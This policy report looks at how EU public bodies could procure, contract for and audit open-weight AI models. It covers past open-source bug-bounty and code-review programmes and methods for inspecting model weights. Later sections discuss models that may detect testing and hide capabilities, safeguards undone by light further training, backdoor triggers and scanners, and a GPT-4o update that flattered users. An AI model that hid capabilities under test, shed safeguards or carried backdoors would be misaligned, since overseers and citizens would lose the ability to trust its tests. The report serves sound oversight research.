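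Gates and colleagues are mostly judging the political direction, while the CNLL is judging the legal text, so their views conflict less than they seem to. The CNLL seems right about the text. A housing ministry that never considered open source would not breach Article 41, because the duty to encourage falls on the EU and the member states. The CNLL wants Parliament and the Council to turn the article into an obligation to buy open source, with a documented assessment whenever a public body makes an exception. Its members would profit from that, but the documented assessment would also be the most useful change for anyone who later wanted to inspect models, because it would record what the ministry knew when it chose one.

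In the autumn, a second proposal followed, the Commission's plan to reform procurement rules for everything from furniture to cleaning services. According to FSFE's *Public Procurement Act* (2026), a statement by the Free Software Foundation Europe, the plan includes free software as a way to pursue innovation, but not to make public services more resilient. The FSFE wants the rights to use, study, share and improve software to guide every software purchase. As of late October 2026, this proposal was also before Parliament and the Council.

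### The stricter rules for cloud services

CADA would set stricter requirements for cloud services than for open source. Public bodies that buy them would have to choose services with a recognised "assurance level" from 1 to 4, depending on how sensitive the work is. The levels mostly measure how well a service is protected from foreign control. The European Commission would allow exceptions, for example when no suitable service exists or the cost would be disproportionate.

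From level 2 upward, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) require cloud providers to keep a complete, current SBOM and show it to the independent organisation that audits the service. At level 1, providers assess themselves and need no SBOM. Level 2 also requires source code audits for security-relevant components from manufacturers outside the EU, and a plan for replacing those components if the manufacturer fails. Providers must also ensure that data from the use of the service isn't used to train AI systems run from outside the EU.

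Some of these obligations would be useful for AI. For example, a ministry would want to keep citizens' questions about their rent arrears out of training data. But none of these rules would apply to our ministry, because it planned to run the model on its own servers rather than buy a cloud service.

If the ministry rented servers instead, the rules would apply to the hosting company, but possibly not to the model. A model that the ministry uploads is arguably its own content and not part of the service. The case for including the model in the SBOM is stronger if the hosting company offers it as part of the service. Even then, a source code audit could cover the program that runs the model but not the weights. The controls against remote interference might also miss a backdoor in the model. They seem to be aimed at features that let an outsider reach into a system, such as a malicious update,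 but a backdoor in a model needs no outside connection.

CADA would also require public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems to give some credit to bids that strengthen European industry, for instance by using models developed in the EU. The European Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. This would help a European model in a close contest, but the credit depends on where the model was developed, and a European model can be just as wrong about housing benefit as a Chinese one. The FSFE makes a related point about software, warning that choosing a European supplier doesn't guarantee control.

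### Whether weights count as open source software

Even if Article 41 became a strict duty, it might not cover model weights. CADA uses the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of software, which is the part of an information system that consists of computer code. The code that loads a model and displays its answers clearly fits that definition, but it is less clear that the weights do.

The definition of an open source licence causes more problems. CADA takes it from the Interoperable Europe Act, an EU law on cooperation between public administrations. *Open source licence*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), reproduces the definition, which requires that the licence allow reuse, modification and redistribution for all uses and that users be able to get the source code. The first condition rules out models whose developers restrict how they can be used. The second raises the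 question of what counts as a model's source code.

A model's source could be its weights, because developers who want to change a model usually start from them. Another view is that weights resemble a compiled program, and that the source is the training code and data from which somebody could rebuild the model. Other EU laws don't settle this. Interoperable Europe, the Commission's portal on the subject, quotes recitals from the Cyber Resilience Act and the new Product Liability Directive that also define open source software as software whose source code is openly shared. Under *Recital 102* of the AI Act, however, a model with a free and open source licence counts as highly transparent if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The same download could therefore be open source under the AI Act but not under CADA.

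The CNLL wants the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI written into EU law. This would make the rule clear, but none of the releases that Mozilla compared met that definition, so Article 41 would encourage ministries to use almost none of the models they are likely to want. A looser definition would encourage ministries to adopt models that nobody outside the developer can rebuild, based on an argument about source code that doesn't apply to those models.

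The national laws raise similar doubts. The French wording is the broadest, because it covers using information systems as well as buying them. Italy's comparison also applies to software that an administration adopts for free, but one of its criteria is the supplier's guarantees, and a free download may come with none. The Swiss duty to publish would probably cover the chatbot code that a ministry commissions. If the ministry also trained the model further on its own documents, it is unclear whether it would have to publish the new weights, and the original licence or personal data in the documents might prevent this.

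### The missing contract

A public buyer gets most of its power from the contract. Before signing, it can demand documents, tests and access, and afterwards it can withhold payment or sue. A ministry that downloads a model for free has no purchase contract through which to do this. It accepts a licence, which typically places conditions on the user and offers no warranty of quality. If a chatbot built on the model gives a false rule about housing benefit, the developer has no obligation to the ministry to correct or explain the error.

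Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that this is an advantage, because a government that holds the weights controls the model on its own terms and no longer depends on the vendor's usage policy or on the vendor staying in business. This is a fair point about continuity, but holding the weights doesn't help with questions that only the developer can answer. An inspector who wants to know whether the training data included outdated benefit guidance can find out only if the developer has published that information or is willing to share it.

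Public bodies have long used open source software without a contract with the people who wrote it, by paying someone else to support it. Linåker and Muto describe how an agency can name the open source program it wants in a tender and let service companies compete to install and support it. The winning company can repair the program even if it had no part in writing it. A ministry can hire a company to support an open-weight model in the same way, but it gets less for its money. The company can test the model, train it further or put a filter in front of it, but it usually can't repair a fault at its source.

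The table shows who could owe the ministry something, and what they could realistically promise.

| Party | Contract with the ministry | Could promise | Probably could not promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | None for a free download, unless the ministry buys support | With a support contract, answers about training and notice of known faults | That the model is free of errors |
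| Integrator, the firm that builds the chatbot | Yes, if the ministry hires one | The exact model release, test results, records of changes, access for an examiner | What the original training data contained |
| Hosting company | Yes, if the ministry rents servers | Unaltered files, secure storage, logs, no reuse of citizens' questions | That the answers are correct |
| The ministry's own IT staff | No, but they follow internal rules | Records of the release, the tests and any changes | Anything that only the developer knows |

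Buying support from the developer is worth considering where it is available. Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models, also sells services, and a ministry that pays for them could negotiate for information that an anonymous downloader would not get. But the developers of many popular models are on other continents and have little reason to negotiate with a single housing ministry.

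### What the clauses could ask for

Public buyers can attach the EU model contractual clauses for AI to their contracts instead of drafting their own. The clauses are voluntary, and a group of public buyers updated them in March 2025 with the Commission's support. The full version is for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Among other things, it requires the supplier to manage risks, document the system and its data, keep logs and cooperate with audits. A lighter version covers all other systems. Our chatbot answers questions and doesn't decide claims, so the lighter version would probably apply, but the ministry could still borrow the audit clause from the full one.

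The US federal government has taken a similar approach with different priorities. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to avoid depending on a single AI vendor and to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In December 2025 it added terms for large language models, mainly to carry out a presidential order on political neutrality. Agencies are to obtain an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers.

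All these terms assume a supplier. When the supplier is an integrator using somebody else's model, it can pass on the developer's model card but often can't vouch for it. It therefore makes more sense for a ministry to ask for things the integrator controls or can find out than to insist that it guarantee the training data. If the ministry did insist, some firms would sign and add the risk to their price, which would give the ministry a kind of insurance but no more knowledge of the model, and careful firms might not bid.

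For the housing chatbot, the ministry might require the integrator to:

- name the exact model release and supply a digital fingerprint of its files, which would change if anybody altered them;
- run a fixed set of housing benefit questions before launch and after every change to the model, its instructions or its documents, and hand over the answers as well as the scores;
- disclose any further training and the data used for it;
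- give an examiner of the ministry's choice access to the whole system, including its instructions and logs;
- let the ministry share the findings with other public bodies;
- switch to another model within an agreed time if the examiner finds a serious fault.

The clause about sharing is easy to forget, but without it the integrator could treat the findings as confidential, because an inspection office would not be a party to the contract. The tax office might then pay to repeat the tests on the same model. The last clause is realistic only if the integrator builds the chatbot so that the model can be replaced, and the ministry should ask for a demonstration before it pays.

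Small public bodies would struggle to negotiate any of this, but joint purchasing could help them. Under Article 37 of CADA, the European Commission could buy software and AI systems on behalf of national and local authorities once at least two member states had signed an agreement with it. A standard inspection clause in one large framework contract could then cover many towns, though only for systems that somebody sells. An OSPO could do much of the preparatory work, since the Commission already encourages member states to have their OSPOs advise on procurement.

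In the hardest case, our opening example, the ministry's own staff download the model and run it on servers they already have. There is no tender, no supplier and perhaps no invoice, so no procurement clause can apply to the chatbot, however well drafted. The government would need a rule that applies when an agency puts a model into service, whether or not the agency paid for it. The rule could require the agency to register the release it uses, keep its test results and give an examiner access. The duty would fall on the ministry rather than the developer, which the government often can't command. The ministry would still have no way to make the developer answer questions.

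## Who has audited open source software for the public, and what did it take?

Even if a rule gave an examiner access to the housing ministry's chatbot, somebody would still have to do the examination and somebody would have to pay for it. Public bodies have some experience of both with ordinary open source software. Since 2015 the European Commission, Germany and Switzerland have paid for examinations of programs that their administrations use but mostly did not write. The examiners looked almost entirely for flaws that an attacker could exploit, which is a narrower task than finding out whether a program does its job well.

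### Two code reviews for a million euros

Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used security library OpenSSL, was discovered in 2014. In response, Felix Reda, then a member of the European Parliament, proposed EU-FOSSA, a pilot project to audit free and open source software. The Parliament financed it, and the European Commission's IT department ran it until November 2016. The Register's *Eurocrats to pore over Apache, KeePass code* (2016) put the budget at €1 million. An assistant to Reda wrote on an FSFE mailing list that a Commission team oversaw the project and a contractor, everis, carried it out.

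The team first listed the software the European Commission had installed, so that it could choose what to audit. The Commission's *Project-End Report* (2016) counts 46,243 items, of which 8,226 were open source. The team ranked the open source items by how widely the Commission used them, how exposed they were to end users, and how much they mattered for security. It also asked the public what to examine and received almost 3,300 answers. KeePass, a password manager, and the Apache web server together got more than 40% of the votes, and the team chose those two.

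The reviewers ran automated tools first, then checked the code by hand and designed tests for each program's particular structure. They reviewed all 84,622 lines of KeePass but only about a fifth of Apache, mainly the parts that deal with the operating system. KeePass failed 14 of 218 checks and Apache failed 7 of 160, and none of the failures were critical or high-risk. About two thirds of the checks were mostly manual, and these accounted for almost 80% of the failures, so tools alone would probably have missed many of them.

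This was fairly close to an audit. The reviewers had a list of checks and a defined piece of code, and they concluded that both programs had a good level of security. That conclusion is useful to KeePass users even though the reviewers found nothing dramatic. Reda quotes the main developer of KeePass as saying that the review had led to improvements.

The Commission published the results of the reviews, but security concerns delayed publication of the full software inventory until October 2018 (Reda, 2019), presumably because such a list also helps attackers. An office that kept a public register of the models each ministry uses could expect the same objection.

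### Paying for each flaw

The follow-up project, EU-FOSSA 2, ran from 2017 to 2020 and cost €2.53 million. It relied mainly on bug bounties, in which outside researchers earn a reward for each valid flaw they report. A six-week trial on the media player VLC over Christmas 2017 turned up six flaws, which persuaded the team that bounties worked better than code reviews. According to the European Commission's *EU-FOSSA 2 WP5 D5.1 Final Report, Lessons Learned, and Outlook for Continuation* (2020), the team then ran 15 bounties and cancelled the code reviews it had planned as a backup.

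It chose the 15 programs partly for how critical they were and partly from suggestions by the public and other EU institutions. It also considered whether anyone else had recently tested a program and whether its developers would cooperate. Testing Firefox, for example, seemed a poor use of the money because the well-funded Mozilla Foundation already monitors it constantly.

Researchers sent in 633 reports. The developers accepted 195 of them, or 31%, and 26 of the accepted flaws were critical or high-risk. The European Commission (2020) noted when the project closed that one flaw, in the remote-access program PuTTY, was 20 years old. The team had hoped that more than half of the reports would be valid, but later learned that 15 to 35% is normal. Somebody also had to read the 438 reports that were not accepted. The developers had not asked for a bounty. Intigriti and Deloitte, which ran nine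 of the bounties, complained that they depended heavily on the developers' goodwill, because only the developers could tell whether a flaw was already known.

A bug bounty has no set criteria and ends without a signed opinion, so it is not an audit, however many flaws it finds. If no reports come in, the software may be sound, or it may not have interested researchers. Intigriti and Deloitte observed that libraries attract few researchers, although Heartbleed was a flaw in a library. The Commission's view that bounties are better than code reviews is reasonable if the aim is to find flaws, but a ministry that wants to know whether software is safe enough to use would learn more from a review.

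EU-FOSSA 2 also paid for repairs, after its steering committee asked the team to "help fix bugs, not just find them". It held three hackathons for developers. The founder of Symfony, a framework for building websites, said his group did more than two months of work there in two days or less. The Commission also helped fund an automated system for installing security fixes in Drupal, which it uses heavily to manage websites.

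The Commission has continued to fund bounties since then, and its OSPO has been closely involved. In 2021 another Commission programme paid for bounties on the messaging program Element, the learning platform Moodle and the email server Zimbra (European Commission, 2021). A year later the OSPO itself provided €200,000 for bounties on five programs that public services use (European Commission, 2022). Four were widely used programs such as LibreOffice and Mastodon, and the fifth was LEOS, an editor that the EU institutions use to draft laws. Researchers could earn up to €5,000 for a flaw, plus 20% if they supplied a fix.

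The latest round is potentially much larger. The European Commission's *Relaunch of Commission open source bug bounties programme* (2025) reports that the OSPO helped prepare a new contract with two providers, and that the first bounties would cover software from an inventory of critical open source software in European public services. YesWeHack (2025), the first-choice provider, says the contract could be worth up to €7,679,875 over four years. That maximum covers use by any Commission department, including for internal software. One of the Commission's bounties on YesWeHack's platform covered OpenProject, a project management tool, with rewards from €100 to €5,000. OpenProject's *Securing open source together* announced in June 2026 that this bounty had ended and called it a great success, but didn't give the number of flaws found.

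### Security agencies and hired auditors

Germany has put more effort into code reviews. In 2021 its information security agency, BSI, started a project called CAOS (from the German for "code analysis of open source software") with mgm, a Munich security firm. The examiners have full access to the source code and also test the running program. BSI focuses on programs that public authorities or private users increasingly rely on.

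mgm (2023) reports that in the first round, the auditors examined two video-call programs and two plug-ins for logging in with a German identity card. They found nothing critical in the plug-ins or in Jitsi, one of the video-call programs. The other, BigBlueButton, had two critical flaws that let an attacker hide malicious code in a user name. It also relied on 75 outside components with serious known flaws, and Jitsi relied on 31. An SBOM would have helped the developers notice these components without an expert review.

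The second round covered Mastodon and the messaging system Matrix. Heise's *BSI discovers serious vulnerabilities in Mastodon, some minor ones in Matrix* reports two high-risk flaws in Mastodon. Element, the company that develops much of the Matrix software, complained in *BSI funds security analysis of Matrix* that Heise had turned a good result into bad news, and thanked Heise for correcting the headline. A public inspector of AI models would have the same problem, probably worse, because every examination finds something and few readers can tell a minor fault from a dangerous one.

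The third round, in 2024, shows why the choice of software matters. BSI and mgm found only minor flaws in KeePass, which had already been through the 2016 review and a bug bounty, but serious ones in Vaultwarden, a newer password manager. Heise's *Password manager* explains that someone who left an organisation kept a working key to its stored data and could use a second flaw to get at the data. KeePass had changed since 2016, so checking it again had some value, but the money spent on Vaultwarden achieved more.

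BSI's audit of LibreOffice, the free office suite, is the most useful example for anyone designing a contract. BSI's *P603 Sicherheit in LibreOffice 2 (SiLO2)* (2023) splits the work into two lots, one for improving LibreOffice's security and one for auditing the modified program. The auditor could have no connection with the firm making the improvements or with LibreOffice's creators. If the audit found critical flaws, BSI could order repairs from the first firm and then have the auditor check that they had not caused new flaws. Three small or medium-sized firms bid for the audit, and Open Source Security GmbH won it for €85,200 before tax.

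Germany also has the Sovereign Tech Agency, a state-owned company that supports the open source components other software depends on. Its resilience programme includes security audits and direct contributions to projects. The agency has put out to tender both the audits and work on making development and supply chains safer, under a framework agreement of up to four years. YesWeHack says the agency runs bug bounties on YesWeHack's platform, including one for Log4j, which had one of the most damaging flaws on record.

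Switzerland tried a different division of labour between November 2024 and June 2025. *Pilot project for testing security vulnerabilities in open source software* (2025), from the national cyber security centre (NCSC), describes how a national test institute did the technical work while NCSC dealt with the developers. Security officers from the federal government, cantons and communes helped choose two programs, TYPO3 for websites and QGIS for maps. The institute found 14 flaws, one critical and three high-risk. The developers fixed all the relevant ones within 90 days, and the institute published its test reports. NCSC is looking for permanent funding for such tests.

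### What an audit or a flaw costs

Only some of these programmes have published enough figures to calculate a cost per unit. We calculated the unit costs below ourselves from the published amounts.

| What the money covers | Amount | Divided by | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-FOSSA pilot, whole budget | €1 million | 2 code reviews | €500,000 |
| EU-FOSSA pilot, whole budget | €1 million | 21 failed checks | about €48,000 |
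| EU-FOSSA 2, rewards only | €200,870 | 195 accepted flaws | about €1,030 |
| EU-FOSSA 2, all security work | €1.16 million | 195 accepted flaws | about €5,900 |
| EU-FOSSA 2, all security work | €1.16 million | 26 critical or high-risk flaws | about €44,500 |
| EU-FOSSA 2, whole project | €2.53 million | 195 accepted flaws | about €13,000 |
| BSI, LibreOffice audit | €85,200 | 1 audit | €85,200 |

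The €500,000 per review far overstates the price of reviewing code, because the pilot's budget also paid for the inventory and for developing a review method. BSI's €85,200 is a better guide to what a single audit costs when the client already knows what it wants. The €1,030 is too low because it leaves out payments to the companies that ran the bounties. The European Commission's *Commission announces bug bounty awards* (2019) lists contracts totaling €838,000 for the 15 programs, and the rewards came to about a quarter of that. The €5,900 includes the payments to the companies, but also the cost of the hackathons and the work on Drupal, which mainly fixed flaws.

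These figures exclude the time that developers, many of them volunteers, spent reading the reports and writing the fixes. They also exclude the work of installing the fixed version on thousands of computers. People outside the project do this work, so the full cost of a bounty is higher than what the funding body pays.

Cost per flaw is also a bad target. Apache did well in its review, which made its flaws expensive to find, and a program full of flaws would have had a much lower cost per flaw. An office that had to justify its budget this way would have a reason to pick badly written software that few people use. The number of agencies that rely on a program, and whether anyone else has examined it recently, seem to be better guides to what to fund.

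### From selection to update

The programmes differ in their details, but the work tends to go through the same steps:

1. **Selection.** The public body draws up an inventory and decides which programs matter most. EU-FOSSA 2 also wanted to include software that the Commission was planning to introduce, but too few departments answered its emails.
2. **Scoping.** The client and the examiner settle which version and which parts to examine. In Vaultwarden's case this was version 1.30.3. The findings don't automatically apply to any other version.
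3. **Contract.** This can be slow. Procurement delayed the EU-FOSSA 2 bounties until the end of 2018. Each bounty also had its own fixed budget, so the team couldn't move money from a program where researchers found little to one where they found a lot.
4. **Examination.** BSI and mgm spent about twelve weeks on Jitsi and BigBlueButton.
5. **Private disclosure.** The examiner tells the developers about a flaw before telling anyone else, and gives them time to fix it. This is called coordinated disclosure. BSI asks outside researchers to follow the same principle and to report a flaw first to the manufacturer or to the owner of the system.
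6. **Repair.** The developers write a fix, or accept one that a researcher has offered, and release a new version.
7. **Publication.** The examiner publishes the findings, ideally once the new version is available. mgm's report on Vaultwarden was ready on 11 June 2024, the developers released their fixes on 11 August, and BSI published the report after that.
8. **Update.** Every organisation that runs the program installs the new version.

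A public body with enough money can complete the first four steps alone. After that, it needs developers who respond, understand the problem and can fix it, and then administrators who install the update. Publishing the report makes installing the update urgent, because attackers can read the report too.

If the developers don't respond, the examiner has to choose between publishing a flaw that nobody has fixed and leaving users unaware of it. But if the software is open source, someone else can fix the flaw, because the licence allows anyone to change the code. BSI relied on this when it reserved the option to pay for repairs to LibreOffice. An inspector who found a fault in the housing ministry's model could complete the first five steps in much the same way, but the sixth would often fail, because even the developer usually can't repair an individual fault in the weights.

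### Who did the examining

In the published accounts of these programmes, OSPO staff never do the testing. A contractor did it in the EU-FOSSA pilot, and the bug bounties relied on independent researchers organised by hired companies. BSI, a security agency with its own experts, worked with mgm on the CAOS reviews and hired a separate firm for LibreOffice. The Swiss used a test institute. Both EU-FOSSA projects began before the Commission had an OSPO, so they aren't evidence against OSPOs. But the Commission's OSPO, which has existed since 2020, has also hired others to find flaws.

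This makes the OSPO a client that can find out which programs agencies depend on, pay for an examination and put the examiners in touch with developers it already knows. The office of about three people was able to manage a €200,000 bounty round because Intigriti supplied the platform and the researchers. An OSPO could probably do the same for models if there were firms able to examine them.

Commissioning an audit well still takes expertise. Some of the consultants the EU-FOSSA 2 team hired for studies mistook open source software for unlicensed software, and the team had to spend considerable effort educating them. It also struggled to find a project manager until it used a contract with significantly higher daily rates. An office that knew nothing about AI models would have trouble setting a sensible scope for an audit and might not notice if the result was poor.

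The client also decides what to examine and, in many cases, what to publish. Hiring an outside firm reduces an OSPO's conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the OSPO could still choose a narrow scope or delay the report. The Swiss arrangement also reduces the conflict, by giving the testing and the contact with developers to two separate organisations, neither of which is responsible for promoting open source.

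### CADA's rules for auditors

CADA would set much more formal rules for auditing than any of these programmes. The European Commission wants the criteria behind its assurance levels for cloud services to be auditable, and Article 20 and the surrounding provisions set out requirements for auditors. Auditors would have to be free of certain ties to the cloud provider for set periods, and they could not accept a fee that depends on the result. They would give a reasoned positive or negative opinion at the end of each audit. The scheme also includes an annual review and a public register.

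The software programmes meet these standards only in part. BSI's rule that the LibreOffice auditor have no connection with the developers is a simple version of the first requirement. But BSI would order the follow-up check only if the audit found flaws to repair, which gives the auditor a slight reason to find some. Bounties break the rule on fees entirely, because they pay researchers only for finding flaws. This encourages researchers to search for flaws, but it would be unsuitable for an audit opinion that might be positive.

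CADA's rules suit cases where the examined company has a lot to gain from a favourable result, as a cloud provider does when public bodies may only buy recognised services. If governments required a positive opinion before a ministry could use a model, developers and the firms that build chatbots would be in the same position, and similar rules would make sense. The annual review would need to change, though, because a developer may release several versions of a model in a year.

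The same proposal creates the OSPO network but gives the auditing to other organisations. This is only weak evidence that OSPOs are unsuitable as auditors, since the cloud audits are largely about ownership and foreign laws, which OSPOs have never specialised in. Still, CADA as it stands would give an OSPO neither the task of auditing models nor the powers to do it.

An audit of the ministry's chatbot would also need its own criteria, because CADA's criteria cover control over the service rather than the quality of its answers. Somebody would have to decide how many wrong answers about housing benefit are too many before an auditor could give a positive or negative opinion.

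## What can be established by inspecting released weights?

Even with a limit on how many wrong answers about housing benefit are acceptable, an auditor would still have to find out how many the chatbot gives and whether its model has worse hidden faults. The OECD's argument that open weights help outsiders find faults also appears in an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published, which cites the experience of open source software. The argument is sound for the activities the letter lists, such as benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour), because these involve running the model, but nobody can read the weights the way a reviewer reads code.

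### How weights differ from source code

| Property | Open source software | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Readable by a person | Yes, with skill and time | No, since a single weight means nothing by itself |
| Rebuildable from published inputs | Usually | Rarely, because the training data and code are missing |
| Traceable to an author's decision | Often, through the project's record of changes | Hardly ever, for a particular behaviour |
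| Repairable line by line | Yes | No, since further training changes many behaviours at once |
| Recallable after release | No, but developers can issue a small fix | No, and a new version needs new tests |

A program for processing benefit applications might contain a line that compares a household's income with a limit. A reviewer can find that line and check the limit against the regulations. A language model has no such line. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the model better predicts its training texts. Whatever the model has learned about income limits ends up spread over many weights that also affect its other answers.

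The size of the models makes this worse. gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has 117 billion parameters, according to *The Re-Opening of OpenAI*. Reading them at one per second would take about 3,700 years and would not help the reader understand the model. The reviewers of KeePass, by contrast, read all 84,622 lines of its code. Reading code does not guarantee that flaws will be found, as the 20-year-old flaw in PuTTY shows, but a reviewer who finds a faulty line can point to it and explain what is wrong.

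Programmers can also rebuild most open source software from its published code and compare the result with the program they downloaded. To do the same with a model, they would need everything that went into training. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists what a complete release contains, including the training and test data, the code for processing the data and training the model, and detailed documentation. Most developers leave these out. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) names Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as exceptions with published data and code, and describes NVIDIA's Nemotron models as a partial case. Even with the data and code, an inspector would have to pay for a training run to rebuild the model.

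Tracing a behaviour to its cause is harder still. An open source project typically records who changed each line and when, and often why, but nobody decided on most of what a language model does. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that researchers still lack a clear account of how training data produces a model's capabilities. Models can also infer general facts from scattered pieces of information, so a wrong answer about housing benefit may not come from any single wrong text.

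Repairs have the same problem. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is difficult to remove or substantially change once a model has learned it. A developer can train the model further on correct answers about benefits, but this may change its answers about something else, so the tests have to be repeated.

Casper and colleagues also compare two OpenAI releases to show why recall matters. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Open source software can't be recalled either, but its developers can fix one fault without changing the rest of the program. A ministry that finds a serious fault in its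 model will usually have to switch to another model or work around the fault.

### What tests of behaviour can show

The simplest way to examine the chatbot is to ask it questions and mark the answers. A downloaded model suits this because it stays the same, so another examiner could repeat a test on the ministry's files years later. The provider of a closed model can change it between tests.

Suppose an inspector draws 300 questions at random from those citizens have sent to the ministry, and the chatbot answers all of them correctly. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If it failed on 1% of such questions, it would have a 99% chance of answering each one correctly and about a 4.9% chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of answering all 300 correctly. A higher failure rate would make a perfect score even less likely. The inspector can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below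 about 1%.

As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* independent trials without a failure is 3 divided by *n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions, and someone who knows the benefit rules would have to mark all the answers. A single failure among the 300 questions would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on the use. A chatbot that answers 20,000 questions a month could give up to 200 wrong answers and still be consistent with the perfect score. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. An inspector who tested thirty versions each of ten questions would learn mostly about those ten questions. A random sample may also include few people in unusual situations, such as parents who share custody, although the chatbot may be more likely to give them wrong answers. Such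 cases would be worth testing separately.

The 1% limit applies to ordinary questions and doesn't measure how badly the chatbot could behave if somebody tried to make it misbehave. Che, Casper and colleagues point out in *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities* that tests of inputs and outputs can only set a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. If an inspector gets the chatbot to tell a citizen to lie on a form, the worst case is at least that bad. Even if the inspector fails, somebody more persistent may succeed.

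### Looking inside the model

Behavioural tests also assume that a model acts the same way in a test as it does in use. Researchers who have the weights can check part of this assumption. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone who runs the model can record. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, treats this kind of examination as a separate category, alongside work that compresses, combines or modifies models.

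A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier. The examiner collects texts of two kinds, records the activations for each, and trains the probe to tell the two sets apart. If it also succeeds on new texts, the activations must contain information about the difference.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes on 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, to examine whether they distinguish internally between being tested and being in normal use. The distinction grew stronger with model size, following a regular curve. This worries inspectors because a model that detects a test could hide dangerous capabilities during it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, calls for evaluations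 that still work on such models.

The study doesn't show that the models behaved worse when they were not being tested. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and it may respond to something superficial, such as the layout of exam questions. An examiner can get better evidence by changing the activations and checking whether the answers change. For the housing chatbot, an easier precaution is to write test questions that look like messages from citizens, with spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, and compare the results with those from neatly worded questions.

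Probes could eventually help with audits, for instance by flagging answers that the model has made up. But the examiner has to decide what to look for and have labelled examples of it. A probe for made-up answers wouldn't detect a backdoor, and there is no list of everything worth looking for.

### How well safeguards survive further training

Developers usually train models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. People who download the weights can train the model further, which may weaken these safeguards. A tampering test estimates how much further training the safeguards can withstand. The tester trains a copy of the model in a controlled setting and checks at intervals how often it still declines the requests it should. Each check also measures how well the copy does ordinary tasks, because a copy that has lost most of its abilities along with its safeguards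 is less of a threat.

Training on fewer than 100 examples can undo current techniques for making open-weight models more resistant to hostile training, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, estimated that the best techniques withstand a few dozen to a couple of hundred steps of such training, where each step is one adjustment of the weights.

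Filtering harmful material out of the training data seems to work better than adding defences afterwards. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found with two research partners that filtering could be more than ten times as effective. But Casper and colleagues mention a case in which it didn't work for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering is more promising for whole fields of science than for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to refuse. An inspector would therefore have to test a model rather than assume it is resistant because its developer filtered the data.

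Such tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are, because someone else may train the model in a way the tester didn't try. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that systematically tests safeguards against further training and other tampering. This makes models easier to compare, but a good score covers only the methods in the benchmark.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI went further than checking whether the safeguards held. It trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes. Even these versions performed worse than o3, one of the company's closed models. METR (2025), a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI told METR that it had adopted nine. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed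 all six of the most urgent ones, such as extra checks on a biology test that was especially important for the risk rating. So a developer can let outsiders criticise such a test before release, although OpenAI still decided which criticisms to act on.

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss the risks specific to open weights. The clearest of these risks is that anyone can train the model further, whereas the developer of a closed model can control who trains it. They propose "proportional" approaches to evaluation and review practice for open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Of 37 model families, only one fulfilled all four of the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none.

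Because of this poor record, a public inspector often couldn't rely on earlier evaluations. The other 36 families aren't necessarily dangerous, since a model can be harmless even if nobody has tested it properly.

The housing ministry's main reason to run a tampering test is probably that its own changes could weaken the model's safeguards. Deliberate misuse is less of a concern, because criminals who want a model without safeguards can download one themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that users can accidentally weaken safeguards when they train a model further, and that standard evaluations often don't detect this. If the ministry trained its model on old benefit letters, it should repeat the safety tests as well as the benefit questions.

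### Searching for backdoors

The person who plants a backdoor chooses what triggers it, so a random sample of citizens' questions will almost certainly miss it. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens (words or parts of words) and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are then 100,000<sup>3</sup>, or 10<sup>15</sup>, possible triggers. Trying them all at 1,000 per second would take more than 30,000 years.

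Longer test texts help a little. A random text of 1,000 tokens contains 998 sequences of three, but a million such texts would still give the inspector only about a one in a million chance of hitting the trigger. Researchers have also built backdoors that respond to a sentence structure or a style of writing rather than a fixed sequence.

An inspector who has the weights can search for planted triggers instead of guessing them. In trigger inversion, the inspector calculates how small changes to an input would push the model towards a suspicious output, makes the most promising changes, and repeats. Other scanners look for unusual patterns in the model's activations. These methods have found planted triggers in experiments, but an inspector also needs to know how often they miss a trigger or raise a false alarm.

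When backdoors are rare, most of the models a scanner flags can be clean. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoors but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. An office that scanned 1,000 models would expect about 50 false alarms and at most one real discovery, so a flagged model would have roughly a 2% chance of containing a backdoor. The office would need a second, more expensive examination before telling a ministry to stop using the model.

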